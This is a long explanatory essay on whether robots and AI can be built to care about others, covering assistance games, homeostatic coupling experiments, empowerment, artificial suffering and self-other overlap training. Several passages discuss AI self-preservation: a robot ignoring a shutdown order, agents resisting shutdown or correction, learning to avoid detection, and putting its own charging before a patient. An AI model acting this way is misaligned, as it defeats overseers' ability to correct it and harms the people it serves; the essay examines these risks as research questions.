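The robot asks, although nobody has given it a rule about being considerate. If it were 95 per cent sure that the person wanted a nurse, fetching one would be worth 9 points and asking 8.5, so it would fetch one without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the person has a reason to teach the robot. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may do best by acting differently than she would alone.

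This robot comes closer to empathic concern than one that tries to lower its own alarm. Turning its camera to the wall would not increase its reward, which depends on whether the man gets what he wants. If being moved requires a feeling, a critic could rightly say that the robot is not moved by anything. Its motive would then need a different name, but the man would still get his nurse.

The more serious objections concern the goal. People's preferences can conflict with their welfare, as when the con artist's victim wanted to transfer her savings. A hospital could also put its own preferences in place of the patient's. And the robot's deference depends on a sound estimate of what the person wants. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a robot may disregard a person's order to shut down if its designers make mistakes in its starting assumptions or reward function. An assistance game describes what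 a helpful robot should compute, but designers still have to make a real robot compute it correctly.

### What shared feeling would add

Someone who accepts this reply might still think that affect would make a robot's concern work better, for example by speeding up its decisions. Nerantzi describes a hiker who sees a bear and, out of fear, looks for a way out instead of admiring the trees. Nerantzi also mentions Elliot, one of Damasio's emotionally impaired patients, who struggled even to choose a doctor's appointment. A computer can compare options much faster than Elliot could, but on a busy ward it still has to select which of many details to examine. The linen robot's alarm could do this by redirecting its attention, whether or not the robot felt anything.

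Affect might also help in situations that nobody foresaw. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan, another of Christov-Moore's co-authors, tells Crable that a model flexible enough to do things its makers didn't anticipate can also cause harm they didn't anticipate. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. If a robot registered other people's suffering as bad in itself, it could respond to an injury the list doesn't cover. But an assistance game covers unlisted cases too, because the robot tries to infer what the person would want. Both designs fail if the robot doesn't notice that the person is hurt.

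The most interesting benefit of caring is that it would make a robot harder to talk into doing harm. Nerantzi describes interviews from the 1990s in which James Blair asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry. Some psychopathic people answered that it is not socially acceptable. That is a reason to follow a convention, such as not talking in class, which a teacher can suspend. Most people think hitting the child would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. A language model that helps because it was prompted to seems to be in a similar position, since a different prompt could change its behavior. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who works with Kaplan, has found it easy to get chatbots to take on callous and manipulative personalities, but when she prompted them to be very kind, they became fairly neutral.

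The evidence about people is weaker than these interviews suggest. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's task that made it harder to give strategic answers. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told moral wrongs from conventional ones. Ordinary empathy is also not very stable. The men in Singer's money game stopped showing pain-related responses once the person in pain had treated them unfairly. An aim written into a planner might be more stable than a feeling or a prompt, because no conversation can alter it. But a persuasive visitor might still change the planner's estimate of what someone wants, for example by convincing the linen robot that the man in bed four had asked to go home.

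Researchers could test whether affect adds anything by giving two robots the same sensors and goal, but giving only one an internal state that worsens with people's distress. They could then compare how the robots behave in emergencies that neither met in training, and how each responds to someone who argues that the patient does not matter.

### What it would cost

In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked volunteers to listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness. They told some to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. The volunteers could then move her up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. A third of those who stayed objective moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who imagined her feelings. The people who favoured her agreed that doing so was less fair.

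In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom uses such results to argue against empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. People feel it more readily for those who are attractive or similar to them, and one child's story can move them more than the deaths of thousands. It can also make them want to hurt whoever caused the suffering. Bloom recommends *rational compassion*, which means caring about people's welfare and working out carefully how to improve it, without sharing their pain.

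Some researchers hope that simulated empathy could improve on human empathy. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) cites Bloom for the idea that it might avoid human bias and selectiveness. *Computer says "No"* (2022) argues that if Bloom is right, conversational AI should aim for rational compassion instead of imitating people. It also warns that a system that can tell what pleases people can tell what hurts them. *In praise of empathic AI* says that AI's expressions of empathy appear impartial, but cautions that unconditional support could make recipients self-centred.

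Batson's experiment counts against more than shared pain. What he calls empathy is a warm concern for someone in need, which is closer to the compassion that Bloom wants to keep. In other experiments, Batson found that the same concern leads people to help a stranger even when they could easily walk away. The volunteers were unfair because they were thinking about one child on a list of many. A robot without emotions could be just as unfair. In an assistance game with the man in bed four, only his preferences count, so the robot would call the ward's only nurse away from a bleeding patient for him.

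Designers could include every patient's preferences in the robot's goal, but they would then have to decide how much each should count. They could also let an alarm triggered by distress direct the robot's attention while a separate rule divided its time among patients, so that it didn't favour whoever triggered the alarm most strongly. But the rule could act only on distress the robot had detected, and an alarm that responds to frightened faces will miss a woman who goes quiet when afraid. It may also miss an autistic patient whose frightened expression differs from the faces in the robot's training data.

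## Can concern for others grow out of a robot's own needs?

The designers of an assistance game have to write concern for other people into the robot's goal. Damasio and several of his colleagues instead want to give a machine needs of its own and see whether an interest in other people's needs can develop from them.

### A body the robot can lose

If the hospital's linen robot fell down a stairwell, the hospital would lose an expensive machine, but nothing in the robot would register a loss. It delivers sheets only because the hospital wants them delivered. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose that a machine in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal, to preserve itself.

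Living things preserve themselves through *homeostasis*, keeping internal quantities such as energy or temperature within the range they need to function. In this account, a feeling is the mental expression of how well the body is doing, and it helps guide behaviour. A machine that regulated itself similarly might acquire a source of motivation and come to care about what it did. Man and Damasio look to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. The work they cite includes electronic materials that heal themselves and an electronic skin that detects and locates damage, which could let a robot register a small cut before it lost the use of an arm.

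The original claim is that a self-regulating machine might, under certain conditions, acquire something akin to feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* simplifies this, saying that a robot that can sense danger to its existence would have to develop feelings to survive. Robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers when the battery runs low, but Lim and Yalçin observe that people don't readily credit them with feelings for doing so.

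Such a cleaner has a need but very little *vulnerability*, in Man's later sense of the word. A vulnerable agent's condition affects its ability to look after itself. For example, a tired person may cook badly, eat worse and become more tired. A cleaner that runs at full power until it stops doesn't have this problem.

Having something to lose does not by itself give anyone a reason to care about others. The con artist has a body he can lose, and he probably takes good care of it without caring about other people. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The machine therefore needs both a condition of its own that can be disturbed and a connection that makes harm to other people disturb it.

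### How a need becomes a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides how much each outcome is worth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a form of learning in which the worth of an outcome depends on the agent's internal state. They define a *drive*, D, which is a number that grows as that state moves away from its preferred value. An action earns a reward by reducing the drive:

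r = β(D_t − D_t+1)

D_t is the drive before the action, D_t+1 is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale.

Suppose the linen robot's preferred charge is 80 per cent, its drive is the distance from that value, and β is 1. Charging from 50 to 70 per cent cuts the drive from 30 to 10, so the robot receives a reward of 20. Charging from 70 to 90 per cent adds the same amount of electricity, but the robot gets no reward because the battery is still 10 points away from 80 per cent.

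Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximising these rewards also minimises its deviations over time, provided it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without that discounting, a later recovery would cancel out any loss, so a robot that let its battery fall to 5 per cent before recharging would earn the same total as one that kept it near 80 per cent.

The theory also explains how an agent can act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals repeatedly received a signal followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop in temperature, and when the signal came without the alcohol, their bodies warmed above normal. A simulated agent with a temperature drive learned the same response. A linen robot could similarly learn to charge before a long night round.

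### Sharing food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used this kind of reward to study when an agent with needs will help another. They took the idea from experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it with another monkey through a mesh.

In their simulation, an agent called the Possessor controls the food, and a second agent, the Partner, cannot act. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. A run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

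The researchers gave each state a desirability, 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, and defined the drive as the negative logarithm of that number. An agent with high energy therefore has a drive of −ln 0.95 = 0.051, and an agent with low energy has a drive of −ln 0.05 = 2.996. They compared four versions of the Possessor:

| Condition | Does the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive add to the Possessor's own? |
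|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

Adding another agent's drive to one's own in this way, with some weight, is *homeostatic coupling*. In the affective and full conditions the weight was one half:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor eats, neither state changes. If it passes the food, the Partner's energy becomes high, but the Possessor has a 10 per cent risk of going hungry. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346.

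| | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Drive without coupling | Drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| After eating | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| After passing the food (expected) | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, passing the food raises the Possessor's expected drive by 0.29, while eating leaves it unchanged, so an agent that acts to keep its drive low will eat. With coupling, passing lowers the drive from 1.55 to 0.37.

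Weak coupling is enough to make the Possessor pass in this single step. It loses a tenth of the difference between the two drives by passing, so passing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. But if both agents are hungry and the weight is one half, eating lowers the coupled drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

The simulation results matched these calculations. The researchers trained 20 Possessors in each condition, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. In the none and cognitive conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and the runs remained short. The runs became long in the affective and full conditions. A Possessor in the affective condition could not see when its Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. In the full condition, it passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

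The failure in the cognitive condition confirms that an agent can observe a need and have no reason to act on it, but it doesn't show that observing a need never leads to helping. Yoshida and Man had already worked out that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that regulates only itself, so information about the Partner could not have improved its decision. The end of a run didn't reduce its reward either, since a fed Possessor that keeps eating earns a reward of zero at every step.

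### Moving around and reading expressions

In a second environment, the Possessor had to work harder to help. It moved along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner confined to the left. Energy now varied continuously, with a preferred value of 0, and the drive was the square of the energy. Each step used 0.003 units, a meal restored 0.1, and a run ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1.

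Squaring the drive makes large needs count for much more than small ones. Suppose the Possessor holds food, its own energy is −0.1 and the Partner's is −0.5. If it eats, its own squared deviation falls from 0.01 to 0, and with the researchers' β of 100 this earns 1 point. If it passes the food, the Partner's falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which earns 4.5 points even at half weight. (Both figures ignore the small cost of the step itself.)

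The third environment was an open field where both agents could move, collect food, eat it and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and depended on the other to feed it. An accident could also immobilise an agent at any time. In one recorded sequence, an agent collects a food pellet, returns to its immobilised companion and feeds it until it can move again. Helping emerged in both of these environments when the agents had coupled drives, but not in the "none" or "cognitive" conditions.

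In all these tests, the simulator supplied the Partner's true energy level. A real robot would have to infer a person's condition from what it could observe, so Yoshida and Man added a simple equivalent of a face. The same fixed neural network turned each agent's energy into an expression made of five numbers. The Possessor could observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then applied this *self-decoder* to the Partner's expression and used the result to estimate the Partner's drive. Leonardo used the same self-as-simulator method for beliefs instead of bodily needs.

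The researchers tested the decoder in the food-sharing and five-position environments. In the five-position environment, they also ran an ablation in which the decoder kept its random starting values. The table gives the average run length in steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observing the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
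| Cognitive, observing the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, observing the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, observing the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that began at 0 and never ate would reach −1 after about 333 steps, close to the length of the runs in the cognitive condition. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but the benefit is uncertain in the affective condition because the intervals overlap. The researchers did not expect an untrained decoder to help and could not fully explain why it did.

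### Did the designers put the concern in by hand?

Yoshida and Man say that helping emerges when the agents have coupled drives, but they chose the coupling and its weight, and so built in a reward for helping. If the drive is D_self + 0.5 × D_partner, an agent is rewarded for reducing its own drive and half as much for an equal reduction in its partner's. This has the same form as the rule that made MIT's simulated robots help one another. A weight of −0.5 would have rewarded the Possessor when its Partner grew hungrier.

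The Possessor would help even without a need of its own. Without D_self, passing food to a hungry Partner would still lower the drive, from 1.50 to 0.03. But the Possessor would have no reason to eat, and the run would end after about 20 steps on average. Its own need keeps it alive and makes it weigh what it gives up by helping, but its concern for the Partner comes from the second term.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) defends coupling against the charge that it is just a renamed social bonus. Sanyal hand-built a small controller, with no learning, whose planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state. The partner's distress first disturbs that state, which then changes several quantities the planner uses, including stand-ins for arousal and for how pleasant the state is. In a simulated corridor, the coupled agent fetched food, carried it to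 its partner and handed it over at the ninth step. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy.

A state that influences much of what an agent does is closer to affective empathy than an isolated bonus is. But whether the agent helps still depends on the weight. In a one-step test, Sanyal's agent kept its food unless the weight was about 0.91 or higher. In the corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when the agents used little energy. When they used more, the agent did not rescue its partner in time at any weight up to 1. Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy.

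Someone could reply that nobody chooses their own capacity for concern either, since evolution shaped it. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) show how selection can take the place of a designer. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for each item or share it equally among the other seven. Robots with larger rewards were more likely to pass on their genes, which set the connections in their neural networks.

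Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism will spread when rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness between the giver and the others, b is the benefit to the others and c is the cost to the giver. If sharing costs the giver 1 point and brings the others 4, it should spread when relatedness is above 0.25. As the rule predicts, after 500 generations robots shared most of their food when relatedness was above c/b and little when it was below. Among unrelated robots, sharing stayed close to zero even when the benefit was a hundred times the cost.

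Nobody programmed these robots to share, although the researchers set how much a robot lost by sharing, how much the others gained and how closely they were related. The linen robot has no relatives among the patients, so this kind of selection would give it no concern for them unless designers let only the most helpful robots reproduce, which would be another way of choosing the goal. A robot's concern is not a pretence just because someone chose it. Since people chose it, though, the experiments show how an agent acts once another's distress affects its drive, rather than how it could come to care by itself.

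The agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments also had identical bodies and expressions. If the linen robot slows down when its battery is low and judges people by its own example, it could conclude that a patient shuffling along after a hip operation has run out of energy. A worse problem arises if the man in bed four has to fast before his anaesthetic in the morning. He may well be hungry tonight, and a robot coupled to his hunger would receive a reward for bringing him a sandwich. People often have good reasons to put up with a bodily need, and an energy drive doesn't represent those reasons.

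All this evidence comes from simulations in which a partner cannot exaggerate its hunger, refuse food or ask for something else. The coupled agents also could not reduce their own distress by looking away. A robot that estimated a person's distress from its camera might be able to do this, unless it kept a record of that distress until new evidence arrived, as Leonardo did with beliefs.

### Does mortality lead to care?

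In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, propose that care for others can follow from two facts about having a body. This would remove the need to choose a weight. They describe the two facts with phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *Being-in-the-world* means that an agent's sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the environment, which can damage them. *Being-towards-death* means that the agent will drift towards a state from which it cannot recover unless it works to prevent this.

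An agent in this position has to preserve its ability to act. Researchers measure this ability with *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In a simple case where each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A robot that can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach two has 1 bit. A robot that will never move again has none, because whatever it tries has the same result. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long life therefore avoids death and anything else that closes off its options.

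Other agents also affect those options. They can block a corridor or repair a wheel, and two agents working together can often do things neither could alone. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that when an agent's future depends on others, protecting their ability to act becomes "instrumentally valuable". This gives the linen robot a good reason to look after the technician who replaces its batteries, but not a man with advanced dementia. Keeping him well would leave the robot with fewer options, because he will never repair anything and his demands may take up its whole afternoon.

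Even the technician might want a different kind of concern, because the robot would have a reason to keep her healthy and available but no reason to be pleased when she retired.

Another argument in the paper relies less on usefulness. An agent with imperfect control over its own body has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. Its model of itself may come to include anything that moves predictably with it and helps it survive, including other agents, which it would then protect as it protects its own arm. This would help explain why social animals quickly take to others who move in time with them. But neither the man with dementia nor a newborn baby is predictable or well coordinated with the robot. A robot that extended its sense of self in this way would favour reliable partners over many of the people who most need care.

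Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent aims to keep as many actions and states as possible open. The agent gives up some of its own freedom so that a pet can move around more, even if the pet is of no use to it. This seems to answer the objection, but the agent does it only when its representation includes the pet's states, so the pet's freedom already counts towards what the agent is trying to increase.

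They also cite the food-sharing experiments, in which agents helped only if their drives included their partner's. In the open field, agents without this coupling did not learn to help, even though they had bodies they could lose and each could need the other to rescue it after an accident. This counts against the idea that vulnerability leads to care without further design.

The experiment is not a fair test of the whole argument, though, because the agents gave little weight to distant rewards. A reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one, while each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. Rescue might have been worth learning for an agent that planned over its whole life.

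A defender of the argument could also say that a robot in an open-ended world can't know who will turn out to be useful, so it may do best by helping everyone. This reasoning gets weaker as the robot gets better at prediction, and Christov-Moore and colleagues expect long-lived agents to develop rich models of the people around them. A robot with such a model would know that the man with dementia would not repair its wheel.

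Evolution suggests another way for care to outlast its usefulness. Some of Waibel and colleagues' groups contained six identical robots and two that were unrelated to them or to each other. The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so those that evolved to share gave food to all the others, including the two strangers. Sharing spread because it usually benefited copies of the robots that shared. Human concern may have spread beyond family and allies partly for similar reasons.

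But selection has to reward helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots without memory met a random, unrelated partner at each evaluation. They evolved to help less often than robots that couldn't see their partner would have helped by accident. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often.

An agent can therefore still care about someone who is useless to it, but only if it already values that person's condition for its own sake or has a habit of helping people whether or not they are useful. Mortality might be part of how an agent comes to have such a value or habit, but it doesn't give a clear-sighted, self-interested robot a reason to acquire either.

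### Machines that might suffer

Coupling adds to Lim and Yalçin's worry about building a robot that feels pain, because a coupled robot would bear other people's troubles as well as its own. With the drives from the food-sharing experiment and a weight of one half, 30 hungry patients would add 45 points to the robot's drive, about 15 times as much as its own hunger could.

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day greatly outnumber people, and nobody can calculate the risk because no theory yet explains what consciousness or suffering is. He would allow the ban to end early or be extended, depending on what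 researchers learn.

Metzinger also proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
- Some of its states have a negative value, which means roughly that it wants them to end.
- Those states are *transparent*, meaning that it cannot experience them as mere representations. A person with toothache doesn't experience a signal about a tooth. She simply hurts.

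A system that lacks any of the four can't suffer, though Metzinger does not claim that having all four is enough. The Possessor in the food-sharing experiment has one bodily variable and a small neural network. Its drive functions like a negative value, but nothing in its design suggests that it is conscious or has a conscious self-model. Metzinger's ban would more likely affect Man and Damasio's programme, since they hope their machines will have equivalents of feelings and help researchers investigate consciousness.

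He also expects suffering to be commercially attractive, because it could motivate a machine across many tasks and the machine couldn't switch it off. This is uncomfortably close to the reason affect is appealing as a safeguard against people talking a robot into doing harm.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for a ban is unsound as he formulates it and rests on a category error. The paper describes the danger as an explosion of human-like suffering, but Metzinger allows that machine suffering might be very unlike ours, perhaps even unrecognisable to people. He also does not claim that conscious machines will certainly exist. To rule out the risk, a critic would have to show that machines cannot suffer at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this without a theory of consciousness, which both sides lack.

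A more practical reply is to preserve the function of suffering without the experience. Metzinger quotes Agarwal and Edelman, who suggest that a system might keep its self-model and still avoid negative states without those states being transparent. The linen robot would then register its alarm level of 0.6, much as a pilot reads a warning light, and would still go to find a nurse. The extra processing could make the system less efficient, and nobody knows how to build it or check that it works. Still, the proposal fits the functional view of empathy.

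Research on the problem carries its own risk. Metzinger acknowledges that the work needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

### Machines that protect themselves

A robot that needs to survive could put its own needs before those of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a power cut leaves one working socket on the ward, and both the robot and a patient's breathing machine are running low. If the two needs produce equal drives and the patient's is weighted by one half, the robot plugs itself in. A weight above 1 would make it choose the patient here, but designers would have to foresee how large each drive could become. A robot that always put patients first might run out of power before the night was over.

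Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Their definitions make this likely, because they treat a state as terminal if the agent can no longer act or recover by its own efforts, even if someone else could restore it. Being switched off is such a state, so a robot that maximised its empowerment would have a reason to avoid it. Crable points out that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection.

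They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than a vulnerable one, which might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. This assumes that the robot already cares more about people than about itself. Otherwise, vulnerability gives it one more reason to resist correction. But a robot that cares that much about people could probably manage with a much weaker urge to survive.

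Metzinger suggests that machines might not need an urge to go on existing. He thinks the human craving to do so is a major cause of suffering and may not be necessary for higher intelligence. Designers could follow his suggestion by making the robot's drive to preserve itself strong enough to send it to the charger, but never strong enough to take priority over helping a patient in danger. The robot would then look after its battery so that it could keep working.

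## Can a robot acquire empathy from caregivers or from its model of itself?

Yoshida and Man's agents helped each other because the researchers had added one agent's drive to the other's. A robot might instead learn about distress from people who look after it, as an infant does, or infer what others feel from what it knows about itself. Both methods begin by assuming that people resemble the robot, an assumption that is often useful but sometimes badly wrong.

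### Growing up in stages

When designers choose a robot's sympathetic responses in advance, the responses tend to suit only the situations they anticipated. In *Towards Artificial Empathy*, Asada (2014) proposes that a robot should instead develop empathy in stages, roughly in the order they seem to have evolved in animals and to appear in children.

The order begins with emotional contagion. In one experiment, a mouse watched another mouse receive electric shocks while a tone played. It eventually froze at the tone, although it had received no shocks itself. Affective and cognitive empathy come next, and both require the observer to tell its own state from the other's. Sympathy and compassion, which are close to empathic concern, come later. Asada thinks they require some control over one's own emotions, as when a calm nurse soothes a frightened patient.

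Asada explains this progress by changes in what a child can synchronise with. An infant first synchronises with an object, such as by banging a spoon on a table. When a caregiver joins in, the infant at first treats the caregiver's actions as its own. It gradually separates the two, partly because the caregiver helps less and less. Rolling a ball back and forth teaches the infant to hold still while the other person acts. Later the child can switch partners or talk into a toy phone.

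| What develops | How a child gets there | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Copies movements and catches moods | A body whose internal state changes as it mimics what it perceives |
| Affective and cognitive empathy | Takes turns with a caregiver and learns that the caregiver is someone else | A reading of its own bodily state, a separate record of the other person's, and a way to hold back a response |
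| Sympathy and compassion | Switches between partners and plays make-believe | Control over its own emotional state, and the ability to imagine itself as someone else |

Asada's model is conceptual. He expects each mechanism to emerge from the one before, but this is still a hypothesis. His 2019 paper *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* adds an earlier step, in which the robot has its own pain before it shares anyone else's.

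Even a robot that completed the sequence might not be kind. Con artists presumably passed through every stage as children, and they still exploit people. Asada places envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune) after compassion in the sequence, because they require even more control over one's own emotions.

### Learning from a tone of voice

In 2015 Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno described a robot that went through a small part of such an upbringing. A low battery or an overheated motor counted as distress, and normal readings counted as flourishing. The robot sent these readings to a central unit modelled on the insula, a brain region that, according to Damasio, turns bodily states into feelings.

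Lim and Yalçin explain the purpose of this unit with a robot vacuum cleaner. An ordinary cleaner might have one rule that turns on a red light when the battery is low and another for when it gets stuck. A cleaner with a central unit registers both conditions as bad, and anything bad turns on the light and slows the wheels. If the cleaner later learns that a certain sound is bad, the sound will have the same effects without a new rule.

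Lim and Okuno's robot learned from human caregivers, who spoke to it as people speak to babies, to praise it, forbid something, comfort it or get its attention. The robot matched its movements to the rhythm of each voice and recorded whether it was flourishing or in distress at the time. When Lim and Okuno later played it new voices, it associated happy ones with flourishing 90 per cent of the time and sad ones with distress 84 per cent of the time.

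The robot had therefore connected other people's voices to states of its own, which a system that only labels a voice "sad" does not do. The test did not measure whether the robot would do anything for a sad speaker. It is also unclear which qualities of speech the robot had learned to recognize. Comforting speech and sad speech are both slow and soft, which may be why training on one helped with the other. If so, a hospital linen robot trained the same way might mistake a nurse soothing a patient for a nurse in distress.

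Leonardo learned about objects in a similar way, using a built-in reaction to tone of voice. According to the MIT Media Lab, its software judged how pleasant and how arousing an utterance was from simple features such as average pitch and variation in loudness. When someone spoke about a toy, the robot attached that judgement to the toy. Lim and Yalçin report that it came to treat a Cookie Monster toy as bad and a Big Bird toy as good.

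This behaviour resembles what psychologists call *social referencing*, in which an infant looks at a parent's reaction before deciding whether to approach something strange. It is an efficient way to learn, because a robot can learn to avoid a hot kettle without first being damaged by one. But Leonardo learned only an attitude to a toy. A robot could learn from a nurse's sharp voice to avoid an infusion pump without registering that she was worried about the patient attached to it.

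Leonardo's method for reading faces came closer to empathy. People who pose an emotional expression can begin to feel the emotion, and the designers gave the robot a similar link between face and internal state. When it imitated someone's smile, its internal state became more positive, and it learned to associate that state with the smile it saw. The MIT Media Lab calls this a "primitive form of emotional empathy" but gives no success rate. The robot could learn this only because the designers had already assigned an internal state to each of its expressions.

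### Simulated pain and rescue

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to model empathy more closely on the brain. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) object that most "affective" software treats an emotion as a label for a face or a voice. They also criticise an earlier virtual robot, which learned from caregivers who copied its expressions, for lacking an internal emotional state and being unable to tell its own emotion from someone else's.

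Their agent begins with a form of pain. They estimate damage to its body from the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses:

F = ½(s − g(φ))² + ½(φ − μ)²

Here φ is the agent's estimate of its body's state, s is the sensor reading, g(φ) is the reading expected if the estimate is right, and μ is the state that the agent's last action should have produced. Suppose an arm should have moved 3 centimetres but the camera shows that it moved 1. The best estimate is a compromise of 2 centimetres, which leaves F at 1. If the camera had shown 3 centimetres, F would be 0. A broken joint therefore raises F, but so would a camera that measured distances incorrectly.

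The agent then learns what its pain looks like. When it is in pain, it makes a distress movement and perceives itself moving. The simulated nerve cells for pain, movement and perception are active together, so the connections between them grow stronger. Later, the sight of a companion making the same movement activates the agent's own pain cells. Other cells fire when the agent moves but not when it only watches, so it can tell its own pain from a companion's. In a grid world, agents built this way rescued companions in trouble. In 2024, another team from the group reported that agents with a stronger empathic response were also more altruistic when helping conflicted with their own goals.

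This design has a counterpart to each of De Vignemont and Singer's four conditions, at least in a functional sense, including a record of the source. It also makes the problem unusually easy, because both agents have the same kind of pain and show it with the same movement. The man in bed four is a harder case, because he is afraid of an anaesthetic while his body is still as he expects it to be.

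### Trading places

A robot without any upbringing still knows something about what is good or bad for itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use this knowledge to estimate what is good or bad for others. *Q-learning* is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates how much reward it can expect to collect after each possible action. Their agent also imagines changing places with another agent nearby and asks the same question about the new position. It then mixes the two answers:

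value = β × (value of its own place) + (1 − β) × (value of the other's place)

The number β sets how selfish the agent is. At 1 it considers only itself, and at 0 only the other.

Suppose a robot can save time by running into a cat. It values its own situation at 10 if it hits the cat and at 9 if it waits. It knows from experience that being run into ends all future reward, so it values the cat's situation at 0 after a collision and at 9 otherwise. When β is 1, the collision is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot hits the cat. When β is 0.5, the collision is worth 5 and waiting is still worth 9, so the robot waits, as it does at any β below 0.9.

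Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in a grid with a robot and a randomly wandering cat. When the two collided, the one that had just been above or to the right of the other harmed it. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived less well, because a selfish robot could make itself safe by getting rid of the cat.

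In a second grid, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to its collector, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The researchers measured fairness as twice the smaller point total divided by the sum of both totals. If the robot took six batteries and the human three, they would earn 4.5 and 2.7 points, and fairness would be 0.75. The results were fairest when β was 0.5. When β was 0.25, the robot left so many batteries that the human ended up with more.

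The robot had a lot of help in these tests. The researchers programmed the exchange of places by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. More importantly, the robot consulted only its own preferences, unlike the Possessor in the food-sharing experiment. Its guess about the human was right because the researchers had made the human value batteries exactly as the robot did.

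### Pushing self and other together

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, try to change how a network represents itself and others. They define *self-other overlap* as how similar a model's internal activity is when it processes something about itself and when it processes something comparable about another. They were partly inspired by studies of unusually altruistic people, whose brains respond similarly to their own distress and to another person's.

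Their training uses pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. The other is the same, except that it is about a burglar called Bob. The researchers record a list of numbers from one layer of the network for each prompt, take the differences between corresponding numbers, square them and average the results. If the lists were (2, 5) and (4, 1), the average would be (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. Training adjusts the network to reduce this average, without rewarding any particular answer.

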